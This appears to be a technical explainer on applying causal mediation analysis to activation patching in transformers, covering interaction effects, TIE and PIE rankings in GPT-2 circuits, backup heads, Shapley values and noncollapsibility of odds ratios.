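The division of the PDE depends on the mediator's reference value, m\*. "No aspirin" is an obvious reference value for a patient, but an activation of zero has no special meaning for many components. If we choose the mediator's baseline value, the reference interaction is zero, as *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* points out, and only the three-way split remains. The PIE and INT are the same for every m\*. The three-way split is therefore usually enough for patching experiments, unless the researcher has a particular reference value in mind.

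### Interaction depends on the scale

VanderWeele and Knol, in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), use data on the risk of lung cancer to show that the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Asbestos raises the risk of cancer by 0.56 percentage points among non-smokers and by 3.55 points among smokers, so the interaction in risk is positive. But asbestos multiplies the odds by 6.1 among non-smokers and by only 4.9 among smokers, so the interaction in log odds is negative, about −0.22. Both calculations are correct, but the difference in risk is the relevant one for deciding whose homes to clear of asbestos first, because clearing smokers' homes would prevent more cancers.

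VanderWeele and Knol add that if both exposures affect the outcome, there must be interaction on some scale. They state this for risks and risk ratios, and the same algebra applies to odds. Let y stand for the odds, with the same subscripts as L. Then

no interaction in odds: y11 − y10 = y01 − y00

no interaction in log odds: y11 × y00 = y10 × y01

Let d be y10/y00, the odds ratio for the PDE, and let i be y01/y00, the odds ratio for the PIE. The total odds ratio is d + i − 1 under the first condition and d × i under the second. These differ by (d − 1)(i − 1), which is zero only if d or i equals 1, so both conditions can hold only if the PDE or the PIE is zero.

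| Direct ratio d | Indirect ratio i | Total if no interaction in odds | Total if no interaction in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.265 |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | 110 |

In the first row, the network's effects add up exactly on one scale and nearly add up on the other. In the second row, the results on the two scales differ by a factor of more than five.

Vig and colleagues' attention results for GPT-2 small resemble the first row, so the choice of scale made little difference there. But the small effects don't explain why there was so little interaction on either scale. For example, separate ratios of 1.10 and 1.15 are compatible with a total ratio of 1.6 if the two changes strongly reinforce each other.

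For larger effects, reports of an interaction should state the scale, because the interaction's share of the total effect depends on it. In the nurse example, INT is 17% of the total effect in log odds, 79% in odds and 11% in probability.

Some interactions remain on every scale that keeps outcomes in the same order. If the mediator's change raises the odds on one input and lowers them on the other, the PIE and TIE have opposite signs on all such scales. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give an example from epidemiology, in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older ones. They also report an attention head in GPT-2 small with an average PIE of +1.09 and an average TIE of −0.47 on the indirect object task. If the effects also have opposite signs on individual prompts, none of these scales could remove that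 head's interaction.

### How large the interaction can be

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive the interaction from the way a transformer adds things up. A component adds its output, h, to the residual stream. The rest of the stream at that point, r, consists of whatever entered the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. They call this the bypass, because it carries information around the component. All later computation, including the measurement of the outcome, is one function Ψ of the sum. The four runs are then

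L00 = Ψ(r₀ + h₀)

L01 = Ψ(r₀ + h₁)

L10 = Ψ(r₁ + h₀)

L11 = Ψ(r₁ + h₁)

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark values from the baseline and changed inputs.

Their first proposition applies the three-way split to patching and identifies the paths that carry two of the effects. The PIE is the effect that remains when we freeze every bypass connection at its baseline value, and the PDE is the effect that remains when we freeze only the component's own connection to the stream.

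The second proposition concerns the size of INT. Let δM = h₁ − h₀ be the change in the component's output and δB = r₁ − r₀ the change in the bypass. Imagine moving the component a fraction s of the way from h₀ to h₁, and the bypass a fraction t of the way from r₀ to r₁. The PIE is the change in the outcome as s goes from 0 to 1 with t held at 0, and the TIE is the same change with t held at 1. They differ only if the outcome's response to the component changes as the bypass moves. Adding up that change over all values of s and t gives

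INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

Here H̄ is the average of the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, over the parallelogram whose corners are the four sums above. The Hessian measures curvature, or how quickly the slope of Ψ changes. It follows that

|INT| ≤ (size of δM) × (size of δB) × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

For example, let z be a single number and Ψ(z) = z², which has a second derivative of 2 everywhere. If z starts at 0, the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2, then INT = 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. This equals the product of the two changes and the second derivative, 1 × 2 × 2. If we halve both changes, INT falls to 1.

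The formula requires Ψ to have continuous second derivatives. Softmax, layer normalization and the smooth activation functions in most language models meet this condition, but ReLU units do not, because their slope jumps at zero.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give two conditions that are each enough to make INT zero, with or without smoothness:

- The input change leaves either the component or the bypass unaffected. In the first case both indirect effects are zero, and in the second both direct effects are.
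- On the parallelogram, the outcome is a sum of one function of the component's movement and another of the bypass's movement. This includes the case where Ψ is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant.

The second condition matters more in practice because both routes can have large effects and still not interact. The interaction can also be smaller than the bound. Large changes in activation make a large interaction possible, but Ψ may not curve in the directions in which the component and the bypass move.

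For small changes, halving δM and δB roughly halves the separate effects but cuts the interaction to about a quarter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this to explain the near-additive result from 2020. Changing "she" to "he" leaves the two prompts very similar, so both changes in activation should be small, and the interaction smaller still. This seems to explain the result better than the choice of scale does, although it is an inference from the similarity of the prompts. The argument is also only an analogy, because the proposition concerns a component's output, whereas Vig and colleagues patched attention weights. A head with fixed weights can still produce a different output when the pronoun changes.

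An experiment on the indirect object task gives more direct support. For six heads in GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the patched activation gradually from its clean value to its value on the other prompt. The size of the interaction grew approximately in proportion to the distance moved, and its sign differed between heads. The formula predicts linear growth when one of the two changes grows, the other stays the same and the average curvature is steady.

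### Where a transformer's interaction comes from

The component and the bypass add in the residual stream, so any interaction between them must arise in later computation. A transformer has three main sources of interaction.

Layer normalization divides the stream by a measure of its spread before each attention or feedforward block and before the final scores. The same output from a head is therefore scaled down more when the rest of the stream has a larger spread. A contribution of 2 becomes 0.5 when the network divides by 4, and 0.4 when it divides by 5. Even a component in the last layer can interact with the bypass in this way.

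A later attention head multiplies a query vector from the current position by a key vector from each available position to compute its attention weights, then multiplies those weights by the value vectors from the same positions. If the patched component changes the query and the rest of the network changes the key, their joint effect includes a product of the two changes. Softmax adds further nonlinearity, since raising the weight on one position lowers the weight on the others.

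A feedforward neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. Suppose a neuron's output stays near zero until that sum passes 1.5, and the component and the bypass each supply 1. Neither alone activates the neuron, but together they do. If a neuron's output levels off as the sum grows, the second contribution adds less than the first.

The outcome measure can add interaction of its own, unless it is a plain logit difference.

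If later computation is the source of the interaction, components near the output should show less of it. The figures that Vaidvanathan and colleagues report for 26 heads involved in the indirect object task fit this expectation. Three of these heads are in the last of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and their average interactions are no larger than 0.021, although one of them has a PIE of −0.85. The ten heads in the two layers before that have interactions ranging in size from 0.07 to 2.28. This comparison is only suggestive, because heads in different layers also do different jobs.

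Transformers built with Tracr show what happens when later computation keeps the direct and indirect routes separate. Tracr compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers already know the network's mechanism. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can then produce an interaction only if some operation combines that component's output with something else that the input change affects, for example by comparing two counts.

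Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs from a public collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every mediator and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the mediator changed the output. Researchers use compiled programs as benchmarks for circuit-finding methods. A method that gives wrong results whenever components interact could still do well on most of these programs, so a good score is weak evidence that the method works on a trained language model.

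### How often the two indirect effects disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also compared head rankings by TIE and by PIE on other tasks and larger models. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
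| Indirect object | The names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Task from the 2020 study | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | Last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | New names, with none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | New names, with none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | Last two digits of a year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

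In the Greater-Than task, the network completes a sentence about an event that lasted from one year to another, and the second year has to be later than the first.

These correlations do not all describe log odds. For the indirect object task, the measure is the logit difference between the two names, which is a log odds. For Greater-Than, Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the mean logit of the valid year endings, those that are late enough, minus the mean logit of the invalid ones. This equals the average log odds over all pairs of one valid and one invalid ending, but not the log odds of a valid answer against an invalid one. They state no measure for the agreement and gender bias tasks. Because interaction depends on the scale, some of the variation between tasks could come from differences in the measures.

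The clearest comparison is between the two versions of the indirect object task, which use the same model and differ only in the alternative prompt. Changing that prompt lowers the correlation between TIE and PIE from 0.919 to 0.509, so their agreement depends on the experiment as well as on the network.

On the indirect object task with new names, the TIE and PIE rankings differ even among the heads with the largest effects in GPT-2 small. Only four heads are in the top ten by both measures. The head with the largest TIE, at 1.21, ranks 133rd of 144 by PIE, and the head with the largest PIE, at 2.58, ranks 12th by TIE.

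### Choosing between the TIE and the PIE

The PIE and the TIE both depend on the bypass, which has its baseline value for the PIE and its changed value for the TIE. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows only through the component, and the TIE as that effect increased or decreased by interaction. This description makes the PIE sound like the component's true effect, and the word "pure" can also obscure its dependence on the bypass.

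Ranking heads by PIE can miss parts of a circuit, as the indirect object task shows. The network has to detect that one name occurs twice and then choose the other. Nine heads in the known circuit help detect the repetition or pass on information about it. All nine rank between 2 and 26 by TIE, but only one is in the top 26 by PIE. That head ranks 19th, with a PIE of 0.02 compared with a TIE of 1.08. The baseline prompt contains no repeated name, so when a patch inserts one head's signal about a repetition, the rest of the network has nothing to apply it to. The PIE correctly measures the small effect of such a patch, but a researcher who ranked heads by PIE would leave out most of the part of the circuit that detects the repetition.

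The TIE can miss components in the opposite way. The head that ranks first by PIE copies a name to the output, and it has an interaction of −2.28, which cancels most of its effect in the changed run. Four heads with a similar function fall from PIE ranks between 4 and 12 to TIE ranks between 15 and 128. (Redundancy among heads is one possible reason, but the interaction of a single head with everything else cannot identify which other heads are involved.)

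Choosing prompts so similar that the two rankings agree can hide parts of the circuit. When the names swap places, both prompts contain a repetition, so comparing them reveals less about the heads that detect it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues find that the TIE then ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads, which belong to the group of nine, outside the top 26. One of these heads ranks second when the alternative prompt has no repeated name. A small interaction can therefore mean either that the network's parts work independently or that the edit did not affect the mechanism.

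Which effect to report depends on the question:

| Question | Effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the change in output would disappear if this component kept its baseline value? | TIE | A low score for a component whose work the rest of the network can replace |
| How much of the change can this component produce by itself in a baseline run? | PIE | A low score for a component that needs the rest of the network to change too |
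| How far does the component's effect depend on the rest of the network? | Both, with INT | One more run per mediator |

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) addresses a question of the second kind. The study gives a model pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", followed by the word "clean", for which the right answer is "dirty". It then scrambles the pairs so they no longer show a pattern, and patches in each head's average activation from intact prompts. The resulting rise in the probability of the right word is called the causal indirect effect. This is a reasonable way to look for heads that push a model towards an answer on their own. The score corresponds to the PIE, except that it uses an average activation and is measured in probability instead of log odds. A head that helps only after other heads have recognised the pattern could score near zero, so a low score would not show that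 the model can do without that head.

If a study aims to divide the total effect, there is a good case for treating the TIE as the indirect effect, because all of it disappears when the mediator returns to baseline under the changed input. This supports using the TIE to measure how much of the total effect resetting the mediator removes, but it doesn't prove that the interaction belongs to the mediator, because the interaction would also disappear completely if the direct route returned to baseline instead.

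Reporting both effects takes little extra work and avoids having to choose between them. When the two are close, either is adequate for that set of prompts, but a large difference is itself a finding.

In epidemiology, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) observe in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that statistical analyses often treat this kind of interaction as a nuisance, and they use three hypothetical examples to argue that it can carry important clinical and biological information. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same position on networks. In their results, the sign of INT, read together with the PIE, roughly separates three groups of heads that an exact two-way split would not distinguish. Heads that copy the right name mostly have a positive PIE and a negative INT. Heads that detect the repetition have a PIE near zero and a positive INT. Two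 heads that push towards the wrong name have a negative PIE and a positive INT.

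## When several components are studied: why their effects do not add up

The exact split divides a total effect between one mediator and everything else in the network. A group of heads or neurons can serve as the mediator, as long as each patched run overwrites all its members together. But the split does not imply that the indirect effects of separate components sum to the total. When we measure 144 heads one at a time, each head's direct effect includes effects that pass through the other 143, so we get 144 different splits of the same total.

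### Four toy networks

Suppose that every component has the value 0 on the baseline input and 1 on the changed input, and that the log odds follow one of these rules:

- Either is enough: the log odds are 3·max(a, b).
- Both are needed: the log odds are 3·min(a, b).
- Relay: b copies a, and the log odds are 3b.
- Majority: the log odds are 3 if at least two of three components have the value 1, and 0 otherwise.

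The total effect is 3 in every case. In the first network, returning a to 0 under the changed input leaves b at 1, so the log odds stay at 3 and the TIE of a is 0. Setting a to 1 on the baseline input raises the log odds from 0 to 3, so the PIE of a is 3. In the second network, the TIE of a is 3 and the PIE is 0, as with the drug that works only with aspirin. Both rules are simple for a network to compute. For example, max(a, b) equals a plus the output of one ReLU neuron that receives b − a.

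The components within each network all have the same effects:

| Network | PDE | TIE | TDE | PIE | Sum of TIEs | Sum of PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Relay | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Majority | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PDE + TIE and TDE + PIE both equal 3 in every row, so both exact splits hold for each component. The sums over components are 0 or 6, never 3.

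The relay is linear, and INT is zero for both of its components. Their effects still do not add up to the total effect, because resetting a also resets b, so both effects include the same signal. Separate effects can therefore fail to sum to the total even in a linear system.

The majority network is the most awkward case because the TIE, PIE and INT are zero for every component. Even a researcher who measures both indirect effects would conclude that none of the three components matters. The effect appears only when two of them are patched together.

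### Heads and neurons in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues compared the sum of the components' separate indirect effects with the effect of patching them all at once. For attention heads, the two differed by only 0.7% to 11.3% of the joint effect across the GPT-2 models, so Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently.

For neurons the sum fell far short:

| GPT-2 model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
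|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another. The shortfall is surprising because their neurons are the numbers that represent the profession word at each layer, and patching the whole embedding layer at that word already makes the full change to the input. If the odds were a linear function of the neurons, the embedding layer would account for the entire total effect. Adding the later layers would count much of that effect again, so the sum should be too large, as in the relay.

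Part of the gap may come from the scale, because these effects are proportional changes in the odds. Without interaction in log odds, the neurons' multipliers would multiply, so many small effects could produce a large joint effect. If proportional changes x₁, x₂ and so on sum to 4.0, the combined multiplier is

(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)… ≤ e⁴ ≈ 55

and it comes close to 55 when the 4.0 is spread over many neurons. That would be an effect of 54, about half of the 112.3 in GPT-2 small, without any interaction in log odds. The same calculation gives a multiplier of at most 8 for GPT-2 large, where the actual figure is 98, and of nearly 900 for the distilled model, where it is 132.

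This is only an illustration, because the published figures are averages over prompts and the limit applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the separate effects summed to 2 on half the prompts and to 6 on the other half. The average would still be 4.0, but the multipliers could reach 7.4 and 403, which average 205. The averages therefore aren't enough to determine how much of the gap is interaction in log odds. That would require adding up the effects in log odds for each prompt.

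### A theorem about groups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact formula for what the separate effects leave out. The TIE of a group, measured by resetting all its members together under the changed input, is

joint TIE = sum of the separate TIEs + sum of the cross-interactions

with one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. For a pair it is

cross-interaction of A and B = joint TIE of A and B − TIE of A − TIE of B

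For three components, it is their joint TIE minus the three separate TIEs and the three pairwise cross-interactions, and so on for larger sets.

In the toy networks, the cross-interaction of a and b is +3 when either is enough, and −3 when both are needed or when one relays the other. In the majority network, each component has an effect of 0 on its own, each of the three pairs has a cross-interaction of +3, and the trio has −6, so the joint effect is 0 + 9 − 6 = 3. A positive value for a pair means each member matters more once the other is reset, as we would expect of a backup. A negative value means each matters less, as when one depends on the other.

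Since each TIE equals PIE + INT, the joint TIE is also the sum of the PIEs, the INTs and the cross-interactions. The sign of INT can mislead. In the first two toy networks, INT is −3 and +3 respectively, the opposite of the cross-interaction, because INT is calculated from changes to the baseline run, and the cross-interaction from resets to the changed run.

Like the split for one mediator, the theorem holds for any network. Each cross-interaction is defined as whatever the smaller sets leave unexplained, so the individual effects and all the cross-interactions must sum to the group's joint effect. A group of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions, which is about 67 million for 26 heads.

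### Cross-interactions in the indirect object circuit

The known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small has 26 heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues list the total indirect effect (TIE) of each head separately, and these effects sum to 5.66. Resetting all 26 heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, so the cross-interactions must sum to about −0.91.

That modest total includes much larger terms of opposite sign. Four heads in the circuit, the S-inhibition heads, steer the network away from the repeated name, and they depend on nine earlier heads that detect the repetition. The cross-interactions between S-inhibition heads and these earlier heads are negative for all 36 pairs and sum to −3.49. Those between S-inhibition heads and the two heads that push towards the wrong name are positive for all eight pairs and sum to 2.62. Separate effects that nearly add up, such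 as those Vig and colleagues found for heads, are therefore weak evidence that components work independently.

Resetting more heads can even do less damage. Resetting all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, compared with 4.75 for the circuit alone, and the same ordering holds on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Resetting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit has been reset, because they then push the network towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

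Feedforward layers interact too. In the Greater-Than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of early feedforward layers in GPT-2 small with averages over the altered prompts. Replacing layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered the score by 0.374 and replacing layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but replacing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate drops. Layer 0 had negative cross-interactions with each of the next three layers, as expected if those layers rely on its output.

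### Backup heads and compensation

The best-known cause of missing effects is compensation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might teach a model to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in models of different sizes and families, but it was incomplete.

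In the indirect object circuit, three main heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that setting all three to zero lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

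This is consistent with the exact split. In the run that gives L10 for the name movers, the backups respond to the missing signal, so their extra contribution counts towards the direct effect. The small TIE correctly measures how much the output would change without the name movers, but it is a poor measure of how much they contribute when they are present.

A completely dormant backup is harder to find. If a head writes nothing on either ordinary run, swapping its two values changes nothing, so its TIE and PIE are both zero. Gong and colleagues prove that such a head can look the same as an irrelevant one when judged by its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing only that head. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the name movers, and rank heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen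 other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. The procedure needs two runs per candidate on each input, but the researcher must know in advance which components to remove.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the eight backup heads do not all behave alike. One has a TIE of 0.05 in the intact network and 0.31 after the name movers are reset. Another goes from −0.36 to +0.24, so it changes from hurting the task to helping. But three of the four that behave most like name movers have almost the same effect in both cases, so "backup" is a doubtful name for them. Wang and colleagues chose the eight by an effect threshold that they called arbitrary. The replacement values may also matter, since Gong and colleagues used zeros and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from another prompt.

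### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation comes from components that were already opposing the removed one. When the signal they oppose disappears, so does their opposition, which looks as if a "backup" component had become active to replace the removed one.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved those neurons gradually from their value on one statement to their value on the opposite statement, and measured how much later components contributed at each step. Of the 81 components that the change could reach, 68 followed a sloping straight line, rather than staying flat and then rising as a component that switches on should. Of those 68 lines, 52 sloped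 in the direction of opposition. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same straight-line pattern, and all seven were opponents.

A linear network shows why this would look like a backup. Suppose a adds 5 to the log odds, and b copies a and subtracts 2, so the total effect is 3. Resetting a removes both contributions, so its TIE is 3. Resetting b alone raises the log odds to 5, so its TIE is −2. The separate effects sum to 1 instead of 3, and the difference is a cross-interaction of +2. Once a has been reset, the TIE of b rises from −2 to 0, so b appears more helpful even though nothing in the network has switched on.

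Other work supports a role for opposition but does not show that it explains everything. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the repair after removing the name movers to the two heads that push towards the wrong name, which push less when there is less to suppress. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied GPT-2 XL with ten heads removed. The output fell by 0.97 logits less than those heads had contributed, and 0.51 of that repair came from components that were neither removed nor suppressing. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components they tested because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of opponents among them may not be typical.

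Correction may also be routine in many models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. It does this in ordinary runs, on nearly every token, and more strongly when the previous layer writes more. If a patch strengthens one layer's output, the next layer may therefore partly undo the change. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads.

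### Patching groups

The simplest remedy is to treat all the components of interest as one mediator. This takes two patched runs regardless of the group's size, and both exact splits apply. In the first three toy networks, patching a and b together gives an indirect effect of 3 and a direct effect of 0.

The result is a single number for the group, which doesn't show what each member does. The researcher also has to choose the group, and a group that leaves out a backup will score too low. Trying every combination is possible only for small sets, because each additional head doubles the number of runs, and the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) ran all 1,024 combinations of ten of these heads, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. It found heads that seemed unimportant when patched alone but contributed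 substantially in pairs.

Vig and colleagues used two shortcuts. One takes the components with the largest separate effects, and the other repeatedly adds whichever component raises the group's effect most. Mueller and colleagues note that such shortcuts don't fully solve the problem of assigning credit within groups. In the majority network, both fail at the first step because every component's separate effect is zero.

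Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, train a search that starts with large groups of components and gradually shrinks them, so it can find components that matter only in combination. They can also hold a random selection of later components at their original values, which stops those components from compensating. In the indirect object circuit, the name movers had a TIE of 0.14 and the backups 0.74 when nothing else was held fixed. With later components held fixed, the name movers had a TIE of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

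Holding later components fixed prevents compensation, but it also blocks the ordinary routes by which a component affects the output. In the relay, holding b fixed would reduce the effect of a to zero. The search also produces a ranking of components, not shares that sum to the total effect.

### Resetting components in a fixed order

To get shares that do sum to the total, we can start with the changed input and reset the components one after another, leaving each one reset. Each component's share is the fall in log odds when its turn comes:

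share of A = L(nothing reset) − L(A reset)

share of B = L(A reset) − L(A and B reset)

The intermediate values cancel, so the shares add up to the joint TIE. Adding the whole group's direct effect gives the total effect. For 144 heads, this takes only 144 patched runs.

The shares depend on the order. When both components are needed, the first one reset gets the whole 3. When either is enough, the second gets it. The knockouts of the indirect object circuit show how much this can matter in practice:

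| Order of resetting | Share of the circuit | Share of the other heads | Joint TIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 4.75 | −1.08 | 3.68 |
| Other heads first | 2.24 | 1.44 | 3.68 |
| Average of the two | 3.50 | 0.18 | 3.68 |

Both orders are exact, apart from rounding, but they disagree about whether the other heads help.

Resetting components in layer order is a decision about how to assign credit. Daniel and colleagues suggest a similar approach for mediators in a causal sequence, where one mediator gets all the effect that passes through it and the next gets only what remains. In the relay, whichever component is reset first gets the whole effect. Layer order also provides no way to order heads within the same layer.

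### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging a component's share over every possible order. With n components, the share of component i is

φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the joint TIE of the set S, |S| is its size, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The shares sum to the joint TIE because the shares in each order do. For one mediator and the rest of the network, this is the split that halves the interaction.

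Exact Shapley values require the result for every combination of components, so they are practical only for small sets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applied them to the three inputs of an attention head (queries, keys and values), which have only eight combinations. For larger sets, one can estimate the values by sampling random orders of the components. A thousand orders of 144 heads would take about 144,000 patched runs per pair of prompts, and the estimates would still have sampling error.

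The average also discards information. In the first three toy networks, a and b each get 1.5, although the components are interchangeable in one, jointly necessary in another and in sequence in the third. In the majority network each component gets 1, which is better than the zeros from patching them separately. For the knockouts, the average share of 0.18 for the other heads makes them look almost irrelevant, although they have sizeable effects in opposite directions. Shapley values are useful for dividing up credit, but they don't predict the result of any particular patch.

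### Following specific paths

A path-specific effect is the effect transmitted along one route, such as from the input through head A and then head B to the output. To measure it from the baseline run, the researcher gives A's changed value to B alone and A's baseline value to every other component that reads A. This is possible in a network because the code can pass different values of A to different components, whereas in patients a mediator would have to take two values at once.

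Measuring effects by path avoids double counting. The relay has only one active path, from a through b to the output, and its effect is 3. But separate path effects still miss interactions. When either component is enough, each of the two paths has an effect of 3 measured from baseline, and when both are needed, each has an effect of 0.

The number of paths also grows very quickly with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or none at each of 12 layers, which gives about 23 trillion (13¹²) paths, even without counting the feedforward layers and the separate token positions. Researchers must therefore either test only a few paths or combine many into one.

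Daniel and colleagues counted the ways to split the total effect exactly into path effects when one mediator can affect the next. Two mediators give four paths: through neither, through the first only, through the second only and through both. Each path effect has eight versions, depending on whether each of the other three paths has its baseline or its changed value. Of the 4,096 ways to pick one version for each path, 24 give effects that sum to the total effect. If we measure each path's effect with all the other paths at baseline, the effects generally don't sum to the total. Three mediators give eight paths and 40,320 exact splits. Averaging over all the exact splits gives another exact split, but Daniel and colleagues know of no intuitive interpretation for it when there are two or more mediators.

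The choice of split matters less when interactions are weak. Daniel and colleagues estimated that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.6 mmHg in a sample of Russian men, and divided this effect among paths through body mass index and a liver enzyme. The effect through the enzyme alone was between 2.85 and 3.10 mmHg in all eight versions, so the 24 splits nearly agreed. By contrast, GPT-2's indirect object circuit accounts for 61% or 129% of the joint effect, depending on which heads are reset first.

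## Averaging over inputs and reporting the result

Researchers need many pairs of inputs to support a claim about how a network handles gender or grammar, and the result depends on how they average over the pairs. They can calculate the log odds ratio for each pair and take the mean, as Ban and colleagues did, or average the probabilities first and calculate a single log odds ratio from them. The second method is closer to the 2010 theorem.

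### Noncollapsibility

Suppose a network can give only two answers, and an edit moves the log odds from −3 to −1 on prompt A and from 1 to 3 on prompt B. The log odds ratio is 2 on each prompt, so the mean is also 2. Averaging the probabilities gives something else:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average probability | Log odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 4.7% | 73.1% | 38.9% | −0.45 |
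| After the edit | 26.9% | 95.3% | 61.1% | 0.45 |

The pooled log odds ratio is 0.90, less than half the effect on either prompt. This difference arises because odds ratios are noncollapsible, not because of confounding or a calculation error.

An input that actually started at 38.9% would gain 43.6 percentage points if its log odds rose by 2. Both prompts start on flatter parts of the curve that converts log odds into probability, so each gains only 22.2 points.

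Stanghellini and Doretti (2018), in *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models*, give a formula for the shrinkage. If an exposure has the same effect β in two groups and does not change the groups' sizes, then for a small change in the exposure

pooled effect = β × (1 − Δy × Δw)

Δy is the difference between the groups' probabilities of the outcome. Δw is group B's share of the cases with the outcome minus its share of the cases without it. Halfway through the edit, the two prompts have log odds of −2 and 2, or probabilities of 12% and 88%. Both differences are then 0.76, so a small shift in log odds changes the pooled log odds by 42% of that shift.

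The gap widens as the starting points move apart. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), log odds of −1.5 and 0.5 each rise by 1, and the pooled log odds ratio is 0.79. If prompts A and B had started at −5 and 3, the pooled value would have been 0.16, even though the effect on each would still have been 2. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) adds that the pooled value generally depends on the whole distribution of baseline risk, not just its average. Two laboratories testing the same network on different prompts could therefore report different pooled effects for an edit that has the same effect on every prompt.

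The problem does not arise with differences in probability, where the average gain is 22.2 points by either method. Averaging log odds also avoids it, because this is equivalent to pooling the odds by their geometric mean. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) points out that pooling this way preserves a constant odds ratio.

### Two exact splits that disagree

Now add a mediator. Suppose that the run with the changed input and the baseline mediator gives log odds of −0.5 on prompt A and 2 on prompt B:

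| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Mean of the log odds | Log odds of the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L00 | −3 | 1 | −1 | −0.45 |
| L10 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| L11 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0.45 |
| PDE | 2.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| TIE | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| TE | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |

PDE + TIE equals TE in every column, apart from rounding, but the TIE has opposite signs in the two averages. Returning the mediator to baseline lowers the mean log odds by 0.25 but raises the average probability from 61.1% to 62.9%, because the probability rises by more percentage points on prompt A than it falls on prompt B.

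Mixing the two methods gives a meaningless indirect effect. For example, subtracting the mean PDE of 1.75 from the pooled TE of 0.90 gives −0.85, which matches neither column. Rijnhart, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator*, describe a similar mistake in the difference method for logistic regression, which can indicate an indirect effect when there is none.

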